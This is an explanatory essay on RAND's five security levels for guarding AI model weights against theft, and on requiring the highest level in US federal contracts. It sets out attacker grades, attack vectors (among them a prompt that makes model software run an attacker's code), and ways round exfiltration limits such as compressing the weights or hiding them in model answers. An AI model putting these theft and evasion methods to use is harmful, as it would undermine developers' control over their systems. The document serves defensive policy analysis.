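# Security levels for AI developers and the case for requiring the highest level in US government contracts

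## Model weights, their theft and federal contracts

Security levels for AI developers are grades of defence against the theft of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They run from SL1, which should stop most amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, offered the levels as guidance, so companies don't have to follow them. The US government could give companies a reason to meet a given level by refusing to buy from developers that fall short of it. It already buys from the major frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

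### What a thief takes

A language model predicts the next word of a text by converting the text to numbers and combining them, through multiplication and addition, with billions of stored values called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds the model text, measures how wrong its predictions are and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little until the predictions are good. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model uses them for everything it does, from translating Portuguese to finding a flaw in a piece of software.

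Model weights are expensive to produce. According to estimates RAND collected, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year) and reportedly cost $78 million. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. Developers also do extensive research on training methods, which a rival starting from nothing would have to repeat. These figures are old and some were never reliable, but the argument depends only on their rough scale. The computing power, data and research all go into producing one file, which RAND estimates to be terabytes in size, small enough to fit on a few hard drives from an electronics shop.

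The size of the weights helps the defender a little, because moving several terabytes out of a network takes time and is conspicuous, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or block. The model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect, fixed before training begins) is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it. Training data often come from the public web or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them. Many staff and customers use the weights constantly, but hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, so a developer can put them behind an interface that answers requests without revealing the numbers. RAND concentrated on weights because they are the most valuable single thing to steal and a developer has a realistic chance of guarding them.

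A thief with the file still needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, a thousand of which make about 750 words). Neither requirement is much of an obstacle to a government. Running many thousands of copies at once would take a large number of advanced chips, which limits how widely the thief can use the model but does little to prevent its use altogether.

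The first advantage of stealing a model's weights is that the developer can't monitor or restrict how the thief uses the model. Ordinary customers reach a frontier model through an API, an interface that passes requests to the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, block a request or close an account. None of these controls apply to a stolen copy running on other hardware. The copy does keep the developer's training to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals with a modest amount of further training. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how users legitimately download a model whose weights have been published, modify it and run it on their own hardware. A thief can do the same with a model that the developer never meant to publish.

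The holder of a stolen model can also build on it. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* says China could use American companies' unreleased internal models for military purposes, cyber operations and AI research. China could also use distillation, which trains a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of the stolen one, to gain part of the benefit of American chips that export controls deny it. These are forecasts based on indirect evidence. The Chinese military already uses openly released American models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones. Still, each step uses techniques that are already common, and only the file containing the model's weights is missing.

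### Why nobody can undo it

Stolen model weights are harder to recover than stolen objects because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The owner may not know that anything has happened, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that does discover the theft can fix the vulnerability and change every password, but the stolen weights will still work. The stolen model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't shut it down, and the thief can make more copies for the price of the disks. The theft loses value over time as newer models overtake the stolen one. How much that matters depends on why the developer, or its government, wanted the lead.

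RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports on a Meta language model that leaked onto the internet in early 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, close to GPT-4 in performance, whose leak the chief executive confirmed in January 2024. These cases are little guide to how a foreign intelligence service would steal a model, but they show that a developer can permanently lose control of a large, valuable one.

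### How the government buys

Federal agencies spend over $760 billion a year on contracts, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024). AI accounted for $3.3 billion of this in 2022, less than half of one per cent, though that figure will have grown since. Suppliers must accept the government's terms to get any of this money, and Schoemaker points out that they often apply the same practices to their commercial work because maintaining two sets is inconvenient. According to Schoemaker, this is partly how the federal cybersecurity framework became a de facto standard well outside government.

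The terms come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 2 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026), part of a current overhaul of the FAR, defines acquisition as acquiring supplies or services by contract, with appropriated funds (money that Congress has voted), for the use of the federal government. The Defense Department supplements the FAR with the DFARS, and other agencies have their own supplements.

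An agency that wants to buy, say, an AI assistant for its lawyers typically starts by issuing a solicitation, a document that describes what it wants, how it will judge offers and which terms the winner must accept. Companies then bid. A contracting officer, the official with authority to sign the contract, compares the bids and checks that the likely winner is "responsible", meaning able and trustworthy enough to do the job. Many of the contract's clauses are standard paragraphs copied word for word from the FAR or a supplement. A company that breaks a clause can lose the contract.

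*‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use security in awarding a contract. A floor excludes any bidder that lacks the required security. A discriminator lets that bidder compete but gives a higher score to a rival that has the security. Tillipman thinks the discriminator is often more powerful at first, since companies start changing their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate, and a later solicitation can then make that security a minimum requirement.

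Many agencies never deal with a frontier developer directly. They buy software from one company that runs on another company's cloud and calls a third company's model. Flow-down clauses address this by requiring the main contractor to pass a requirement on to its subcontractors and suppliers. The Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI, for example, flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Even where no clause demands it, Tillipman argues, a main contractor has good reason to pass requirements on, because it certifies its own compliance to the government and can face liability under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes that certification false. So a developer that has never signed a federal contract can still have federal terms in its customer agreements.

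Even with a contract in place, an agency cannot switch a system on until one of its officials accepts the security risk and signs an authorization to operate. FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, makes this easier by assessing a service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate Consult, explains that FedRAMP certifies the service and the agency authorizes its own system, though people in the trade often talk as if FedRAMP itself gave the permission. The agency is therefore deciding whether it can safely run this system with its information inside, not how well the developer guards its research clusters elsewhere.

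The Defense Department at first let suppliers attest to their own cybersecurity. Schoemaker recounts that a 2019 audit of nine contractors then found that they were missing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Though the sample was small, the audit pushed the department towards stricter assessment, and it is a reason to be wary of any scheme in which an AI developer simply declares its own security level.

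### Three things a security clause might protect

In an AI contract, "security" may refer to protecting the government's data, the product the government receives, or the developer's own model weights. People easily confuse these, and a clause that protects one well can leave another unprotected.

In September 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a clause for purchases of large language models. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it covers the information that agencies put into a model and the output they get back. Contractors may not use that data to train models for other customers without permission, and they must report incidents affecting it within 72 hours. In most cases the contractor still owns the underlying model. A developer could meet all of these duties and still have its weights stolen, because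 the thief would not need to touch government data.

Other conditions concern the product. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the Trump administration to vet new frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development, and to withhold contracts from developers whose models fail, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Such a review would measure what a model can do, so a model stored on a badly guarded server could still pass. More capable models are also more attractive to thieves.

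The developer's own weights are the hardest of the three to cover in a contract, because the government usually isn't buying them. It pays to use a model, while the developer keeps the weights and uses them to serve every other customer. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public API, and installations on a customer's premises. A clause that secures only the copy serving an agency doesn't protect the others, and a thief will go for whichever copy is easiest to steal. If a developer adapts a model for an agency, the developer must delete the adapted weights at the end of the contract under the GSA clause, unless the contracting officer says otherwise, but this doesn't protect the base model.

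Senate bill S. 5601, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require the Pentagon's largest AI contractors to report how they prevent the theft of their model weights (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The bill is not yet law, and it would not set a minimum level of security.

### The proposal

Several groups have proposed parts of a stronger policy. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility and that the federal government should stop treating it as a private business decision. An essay published by IFP, a Washington think tank, calls for a national sprint towards SL5. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, outline a programme that would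 authorize developers for federal use if they adopt set security practices. They acknowledge that it would bind only developers that choose to sell to the government, and that some may choose not to if the requirements are too strict.

Under the proposal, a frontier developer would have to show that it protects its own weights at a stated security level to win or keep federal business. The condition would apply wherever the developer keeps a usable copy, including copies that no agency uses. Flow-down would extend it to developers whose models reach the government inside other companies' products. The required level would start below SL5, the top of the scale, and rise to it over time.

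## The five security levels and the attacker each is meant to stop

The five security levels (SL1 to SL5) come from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report first sorts attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, from OC1 (the weakest) to OC5 (the strongest), and then sets out what a developer would need to stop each grade. SL3, for example, is the security that should stop an OC3 operation.

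### How RAND built the scale

Governments don't publish accounts of how they steal files from companies, so Nevo and colleagues relied heavily on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the wider security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. Nearly half the interviewees worked for companies that would have to pay for the measures. Those companies also have most of the relevant knowledge, so it's hard to see how RAND could have avoided this.

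From the interviews and published accounts of past attacks, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing credentials such as passwords
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server
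- attacks particular to AI, such as a prompt that makes the model's software run the attacker's code
- reaching isolated data or networks
- getting physically into the building
- attacking suppliers
- recruiting or planting people

An attack vector went on the list if the team found a real case of someone using it, if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that weren't public. Outsiders can't check accounts of secret cases, but leaving them out would have biased the list towards attackers who get caught.

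The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each grade would be to succeed with each vector. Scores run from 1, for a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, for more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points. The estimates assume that the target is an average technology company with ordinary defences, roughly SL1, plus any special defence the attack is designed to defeat. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, which may be why a military takeover of the site gets only a 2 even for OC5.

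These scores are less precise than they look in a table. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The team based the scores on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' opinions, but overruled anyone who thought an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

A countermeasure first appears at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack it defends against. Bribing an employee, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so programmes against disloyal staff start at SL3. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from physical traces such as equipment's electromagnetic signals, score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so protection against the simplest of them starts at SL4. The team then revised the lists over several rounds of consultation, partly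 because measures interact and a developer needs a second defence in case the first fails.

The cut-off is somewhat lenient towards the defender. A score of 1 allows a success rate of up to one in five, so the rule can leave out defences against attacks that would sometimes succeed.

### The five grades of attacker

The table gives the upper end of each grade as Nevo and colleagues define it. The last column gives the number of vectors on which each grade gets more than 1, counted from their scores.

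| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Vectors above 1 (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | 10 |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | 15 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | 29 |
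| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the powers of a state | 37 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and the powers of a state | 38 |

The grades apply to individual operations, so one intelligence service can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. Whether a developer has to worry about OC5 therefore depends on how much a government wants its weights, which may change with the next model.

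The budgets cover the operation itself but not the years of preparation behind it. In the team's example, a criminal group might have to pay $500,000, half the OC3 budget, for a way to run code through a popular browser. A state that keeps a stock of such tools can reuse one at little extra cost.

OC3 covers both gangs or industrial espionage groups that have money and skill but no inside access, and employees who may have little of either but can already reach the weights. The team put them in the same grade because defending against each takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

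The largest increase in the table's last column is at OC3, which opens 14 vectors that OC2 attackers can rarely use. OC4 adds eight, including planting a trained candidate among a company's job applicants. OC5 adds only the military takeover. (The RAND report's text gives the number of vectors open only to OC4 and OC5 as eight, but its scores show nine.) OC5's extra money and time mostly make attacks more reliable. OC4 operations have a better than 80 per cent chance of success on nine vectors, and OC5 operations have that chance on 20.

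### SL1 and SL2

SL1 should stop hobbyists, as well as more experienced hackers who try the same trick on thousands of companies at once. A company at SL1 installs software updates within about two weeks, keeps its weights mainly in a commercial cloud provider's guarded data centres, and requires a second proof of identity besides a password for sensitive accounts. These measures work because an untargeted attacker moves on to the next company when a known flaw or a leaked password doesn't work.

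An attacker who has chosen this company won't move on to another one. At SL1 the second proof of identity is usually a code from a text message or an app, and a patient attacker can trick an employee into typing that code into a fake login page. The company also trusts its employees to keep sensitive files on company devices, so an employee's laptop may hold a copy of the weights. Nevo and colleagues consider SL1 unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers.

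SL2 is meant to stop a professional attacker who will spend several weeks on a target. At this level, staff log in with a hardware security key, a small device that responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. The company keeps the weights encrypted on servers and never on laptops, so an attacker can no longer get them by stealing a laptop. The security team sends staff fake phishing messages to find out who falls for them, and an outside firm tries to break in before the company may call the system secure.

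Most of this is standard industry practice. The hard part is applying it everywhere, because an attacker with a few weeks needs only one overlooked account or server.

SL2 doesn't try to stop insiders, and the team calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at this level. The whole relevant development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy the weights to other servers as long as the company tracks the copies.

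Suppliers are another weak point. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors. From there it could reach 366 companies. An SL2 developer reviews its suppliers' security. At SL3 it must confirm that any supplier with access to sensitive material is about as secure as the developer itself.

### SL3: attackers who may already be inside

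At SL3 the developer has to assume that the attacker already has some access, perhaps by being an employee or by taking over an employee's computer. Recruiting an employee is easier than people tend to think. A spy doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign government and can choose a story to suit the target. For example, the spy might tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast about a plan that will supposedly slow it down.

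SL3 begins by requiring that the weights be stored in a small number of centrally managed places. Making another copy, say for a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. The security team then has fewer places to watch and can treat an unexpected copy as a warning sign, whereas at SL2 it might just be somebody's experiment.

Under the insider-threat programme, every employee goes through a background check, and those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. Staff also learn how to recognise suspicious behaviour and where to report it. Nevo and colleagues cite a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. That is a decent argument for encouraging reports, but it also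 suggests that in most cases nobody noticed anything, and the study covers only people who were caught.

For this reason SL3 also restricts what a trusted person can do. Nobody may read the weights directly, and authorized staff work with them through interfaces that make copying hard. The team describes three designs, and a developer can use whichever suits the work.

One design allows only functions that the security team has checked. Most users can send text and get text back. Researchers who train the model further can also send it inputs, receive the results of its final layer and return corrections, without seeing the weights. The team has to check carefully, because a function that looks harmless can expose all the weights. If it returns a single weight on request, a thief can run it repeatedly until they have the whole file.

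Another design lets researchers run any code they like but caps how much data they can take away. The team's example is a gigabyte a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. At this rate one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. If an attacker controlled all 50 accounts it would take 20 months, or two months if the attacker could shrink the file to a tenth of its size, which the team thinks a cautious developer should assume. (The sample figures don't quite fit together. One researcher's gigabyte a month already exceeds the 1 per cent of the file per year that the team suggests as a ceiling for everybody combined.)

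The remaining design is a room where engineers work freely on a computer with no outside connections, and nobody carries electronic storage in or out. This suits the most demanding research, but it costs more and is hard to provide for hundreds of people.

These restrictions get in the way of work. Popular tools for finding faults in models, or for studying how they work inside, need full access to the weights, so they don't fit any of the three designs. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impossible. The SL3 list allows up to 100 people to have output-limited access, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies.

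SL3 companies also enforce security rules where they can, instead of relying on staff to follow them. For example, anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. An SL2 company tells its staff never to plug in a cable they don't trust, while an SL3 company sets its computers to reject devices it hasn't approved. Any change to sensitive code also needs a second person's approval, so one bribed engineer can't secretly add a vulnerability.

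An intelligence service can get around these measures. It can train someone for years and have them apply for a job with a clean record, so the background check will find nothing. It may tap the company's communications. It may also have a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely, but a state may have enough unexpected attacks to defeat both.

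### SL4: foreign intelligence services

SL4 should stop most of the standard operations that leading intelligence services run. At the most critical points, the developer builds the protection into specialized equipment rather than relying on software or general-purpose hardware, because a state may know of flaws in either.

Each copy of the weights is stored in a physically isolated setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre, with a few carefully managed connections to the outside. These connections pass through simple hardware that can request an answer from the model but can't run arbitrary programs, so an attacker who has taken over the office network can't use it to install code on the isolated machines. The developer also removes cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines, bans phones nearby and avoids rooms with windows or thin shared walls. Nevo and colleagues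 suspect that a standard cloud service can't offer this.

SL4 is meant to close a gap in ordinary encryption. A computer can store the weights in encrypted form, but it has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the computer at that moment can read them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights and runs the model inside a protected part of the chip that the rest of the machine, including its administrators, can't look into. This protects the weights only if the decryption key never leaves the protected part, and that part runs only approved code and sends out only the model's answers. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step. As of 2024, though, the versions available on AI chips didn't protect against physical tampering and weren't ready for everyday use.

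The company also needs a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with state attackers. This team can veto product decisions. People with direct access to the weights are subject to a reliability programme like the one for US personnel who work with nuclear weapons. The number of independent security layers rises from two to four.

A top-priority operation could still succeed. Stuxnet, the computer worm that reached Iran's nuclear site at Natanz, shows how far a state will go to get into an isolated network. According to a press account that the team cites, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the site with a USB device, and they attacked five suppliers beforehand. The experts scored OC4 at 2 and OC5 at 4 for reaching isolated networks, and OC4 at 3 and OC5 at 5 for planting a job candidate or getting past physical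 access controls. SL5 is meant to stop these operations, but the team said in 2024 that no developer could yet reach it.

### Limiting what can leave

One SL4 measure works however the attacker got in. The developer uses hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, to limit how much data per second can leave the place where the weights are kept, so even an attacker who controls every program on the server can't raise the limit.

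The time it takes to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A two-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief who needs 4.4 hours can finish overnight, before anyone has looked at the logs, while one who needs 185 days has to go unnoticed for half a year. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a forum post, therefore describes the limit as a backstop that gives the defender time to detect the theft and respond. Nevo and colleagues suggest a much tighter limit for SL4, about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a two-terabyte model, that's 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 25,000 bits a second, and stealing the whole file would take 20 years.

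At least one developer, Anthropic, has limited outgoing bandwidth. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the limits among the measures the company adopted to protect the weights of its Claude models from non-state attackers. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected them eventually to become low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its network, which it says improved its ability to detect attacks.

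These estimates overstate how long a theft would take, because a thief doesn't need the file at full size. Developers usually store each weight with more precision than the model needs, and RAND's team notes that models still work reasonably well with only four bits per weight. Many large models also use only some of their parts at a time, so a quarter of the file might be useful on its own. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats compression itself as a threat, since a smaller file takes less time to send over the same connection. RAND's team advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real one. On that assumption, the 185 days become less than three weeks. The 20 years under the 5 per cent limit become two, and OC5 operations can last that long.

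Legitimate traffic causes more trouble, because answers to customers leave by the same route. Suppose a popular service sends out 100 billion words a day. At about six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes, so its connections must carry at least 56 megabits a second on average, and more at busy times. A thief who took over all of that capacity could remove the two-terabyte file in a little over three days. Under the 5 per cent limit, customers would use up the year's allowance in four hours.

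A developer could reduce the problem by giving each server its own limit, since a protected setup can be as small as one machine. About 2,200 servers, each within the 5 per cent limit, could together carry the 600 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled one server would need 20 years to steal the file, but a thief who controlled all of them could take a different slice from each and finish in the same three days, although customers would notice because they would stop getting answers. Separate limits therefore help only if breaking into one server doesn't give the thief access to the others.

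Compression can help the defender too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text generally compresses better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its answers before they leave can set a stricter limit. If the text became ten times smaller, the thief with every server would need about a month instead of three days. The paper also suggests having the most capable model give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply. This would protect the best weights well, though the replies may lose some quality.

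Pictures, sound and video contain much more data than text, so a service that produces them needs a faster connection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* proposes physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output, so that the strict limit applies only to the language model's output.

Finally, a thief can stay within the limit and hide parts of the weights in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to check for this. The same model can give slightly different outputs for the same input, so the method estimates how likely each piece of text is, given this normal variation. If an answer contains many pieces that the genuine model would hardly ever produce, somebody may have tampered with the server. The check doesn't help if revealing its weights is part of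 the model's intended behaviour. The paper also suggests that extremely slow leaks may not matter economically. This seems right if a leak takes so long that the stolen model is ten years old by the time the thief has all of it.

The people RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would be incredibly useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly harm customers. Part of the disagreement may come from picturing different systems. A research cluster can operate under a tight limit because it sends out little data, but a public service with hundreds of millions of users would need at least a redesign to do so.

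### How far to trust the scale

People use the name of a level to mean either an outcome or a list of measures. SL4 is defined as security that can probably stop most OC4 operations. The SL4 benchmark is a list of the measures that Nevo and colleagues estimate are the minimum needed to achieve that.

A developer can implement every measure listed for a level and still fail to stop the attacker that level is meant to stop. An attacker could steal the weights from a single forgotten copy on an ordinary server, and extra spending on software security doesn't make up for letting anyone walk into the building. Another developer might skip some of the listed measures and get the same protection by other means.

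The list is much easier to check. An inspector can see whether a cable limits the output rate, but testing whether the company would stop an OC4 operation would require staging something like one, and an operation at the top of that grade takes 100 people working for a year. The benchmarks do call for red-teaming, in which hired experts attack the company. From SL4 up, the team must have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. Red-teaming is probably the best test available, but if the team fails to get in, a larger one with more time might succeed.

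The RAND team describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform, not replace, a security team's decisions. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the federal requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes controls equal to those of FedRAMP High, a demanding tier of the federal cloud programme. In both cases, a company needs the protections but not necessarily the certificate.

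The scale is also least certain at the highest levels, which a strict contract condition would require. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Under the first view, going beyond SL3 would waste money, and under the second, a developer could spend billions on SL5 and still lose its weights.

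Public evidence can't settle this disagreement. Many of the national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who reasons from known cases will therefore underestimate what states can do, and the team warns that its own scores may be too low for this reason. This gives some reason to favor the more worried experts' view, although outsiders can't verify what they say.

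The scores also reflect conditions in mid-2024, and the team noted that seven of the 38 attack vectors could change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and all five AI-specific vectors. The scores are for a hypothetical victim with only SL1 defences, so they don't measure how well the SL4 measures would hold up. That assessment depends on the judgement of the people who helped draw up the scale.

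The security levels alone can't show whether a developer is likely to still have exclusive control of its weights in three years, because that also depends on how many theft attempts it faces. Each level describes how a system does against an operation of a given grade, and the definitions use words like "likely" and "most" without putting a number on them. If an SL4 system stopped 95 per cent of OC4 operations, for example, ten unconnected operations would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a company that catches one thief will look harder for the next, and thieves learn from their failures. But a leading state can run more than 100 such operations a year and can aim several of them at the same company.

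## What the highest level demands and how far developers are from it

RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most cyber-capable institutions. This is a weaker standard of proof than for the lower levels. An SL4 system, for example, "can likely thwart" most of the operations it is meant to stop. The weaker wording is understandable, since nobody had built an SL5 system and the experts disagreed about whether anyone could. But it allows a developer to claim SL5 without showing that its defences would probably hold.

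### What SL5 adds

A developer at SL5 keeps all the measures from SL1 to SL4 and adds 17 more. The table pairs each addition with an attack a state might try. RAND explains the purpose of only some measures, so several pairings are inferences from its list of attack vectors.

| SL5 measure | Attack it answers |
|---|---|
| Weights only on a completely isolated network or inside specialized hardware | Remote break-in using software flaws that nobody else knows about |
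| Random noise and delays on the remaining outside connections | Reading secrets from the timing or pattern of signals |
| Mathematical proof that critical hardware works as designed | Exploiting a hidden design flaw |
| Several armed guards at all times | Armed break-in |
| Nobody works on the system alone, even with authorization | A planted or bribed employee |
| Frequent inspection of every device for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables | Secretly altering or adding equipment |
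| Physical removal or disabling of cameras, speakers, antennas and USB ports | Malware that uses these parts to get data off an isolated machine |
| Outside connections to the isolated network only where production depends on them | Getting in through a remote maintenance link |
| No way to recover a lost key or password | An impostor who asks for a reset |
| Protection equal to that for the most sensitive Top Secret material | Eavesdropping on rooms and on electronic emissions |
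| Calculations that take the same time whatever the weights are | Working out the weights from response times |
| Software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Malicious code in a supplier's product |
| Hardware built in-house or by suppliers that trusted experts recommend | Tampered chips or other parts |
| Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for executives and key staff | Threats and extortion |
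| A dedicated team that hunts for unknown software flaws | A state's stockpile of such flaws |
| No security exceptions, even to end an outage | Causing a fault so that engineers plug in an outside device |
| Eight independent layers of security | Several unexpected attacks at once |

Isolation changes the developer's work the most. Training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, moves to a network with no connection to the outside world. Data can leave only rarely, and only after several people have approved the transfer. It must leave on encrypted discs or similar media with a capacity of at most 1% of the size of the weights, or 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. No more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave each month, by any route.

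The monthly cap gives less protection than it appears to. At 50 gigabytes a month, removing the whole file would take 40 months, but a thief who could compress it to a tenth of its size would need only four. (For the same model, the SL4 limit on network connections would allow about 100 gigabytes a year.) Most of the protection therefore has to come from the people who approve each disc, who must distinguish experimental results from part of the weights. That may be difficult if the thief has disguised the weights.

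A model that serves customers can't run on this network, because every answer would have to leave on a disc. For everyday use, RAND proposes a variant of the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that performs operations with a secret key without revealing it. The organizations that certify the identity of websites keep their most important keys in such devices. The AI version would hold the weights, run the model and release only the answers. It could also train the model further within tight limits, but no employee or group of employees could make it output the weights.

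RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Its designers would have to decide how to copy weights from one device to another when demand rises, how to keep many chips in step during training, and how to stop a user from reconstructing the weights from the answers. RAND says it avoided measures that need novel research, but some of these questions look a lot like research. (It also asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for such devices. The standard has only four levels, so anyone copying the list into a contract would need to correct this.)

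RAND gives no overall estimate of how long it would take to reach SL5. It says some of the work may take years, and it advises a developer in a hurry to start the slowest measures while still finishing the lower levels.

It also predicts that developers will need help from the national security community. A company can hire guards, but it can't easily find out which foreign service is approaching its staff. Intelligence agencies are also better placed to know which chip suppliers a rival state has compromised, how to build an enclosure that withstands attacks from a state's laboratory, and which rules for Top Secret facilities matter most.

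### A draft standard

RAND's list describes the goal in too little detail for an architect or a chip designer to work from. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to turn that goal into requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their draft is version 0.1, and they expect to change it a good deal. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began work in March 2025 and has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators.

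The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency. A control is a general requirement with blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one control requires an organization to prevent information from leaking out and to test this as often as it chooses. The overlay keeps the original text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI developers. It covers 43 controls and enhancements (stricter additions to a control) in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. All but one come from SP 800-53, and the other is from a companion publication on supply chains. Organizations that already use the catalogue can easily see what SL5 would add.

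These 43 items are only part of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues began with the requirements that take longest to meet: facilities, hardware and the workforce. A chip company must design security features into a chip before sending the design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation. A developer also cannot quickly turn an ordinary data centre into a shielded one, or assemble a thoroughly vetted staff in a few weeks. The complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information.

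By 2028 or 2029, the Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer could meet this target and still choose to operate at a lower level.

Under the draft, a researcher trying a new way of training a model would work in a building that follows the rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. It would have interlocking doors that control entry, walls that block radio signals, and no phones or wireless devices. The researcher could write and test code there on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in a separate part of that network, a "Weight Enclave", which would run only code that had passed testing and been cryptographically signed. The researcher couldn't write code inside the enclave, and hardware would limit how much data could leave it.

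Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Staff would carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Ordinary traffic between SL5 sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product wouldn't expose it. Racks holding the most sensitive machines need 100 decibels of shielding, which reduces the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

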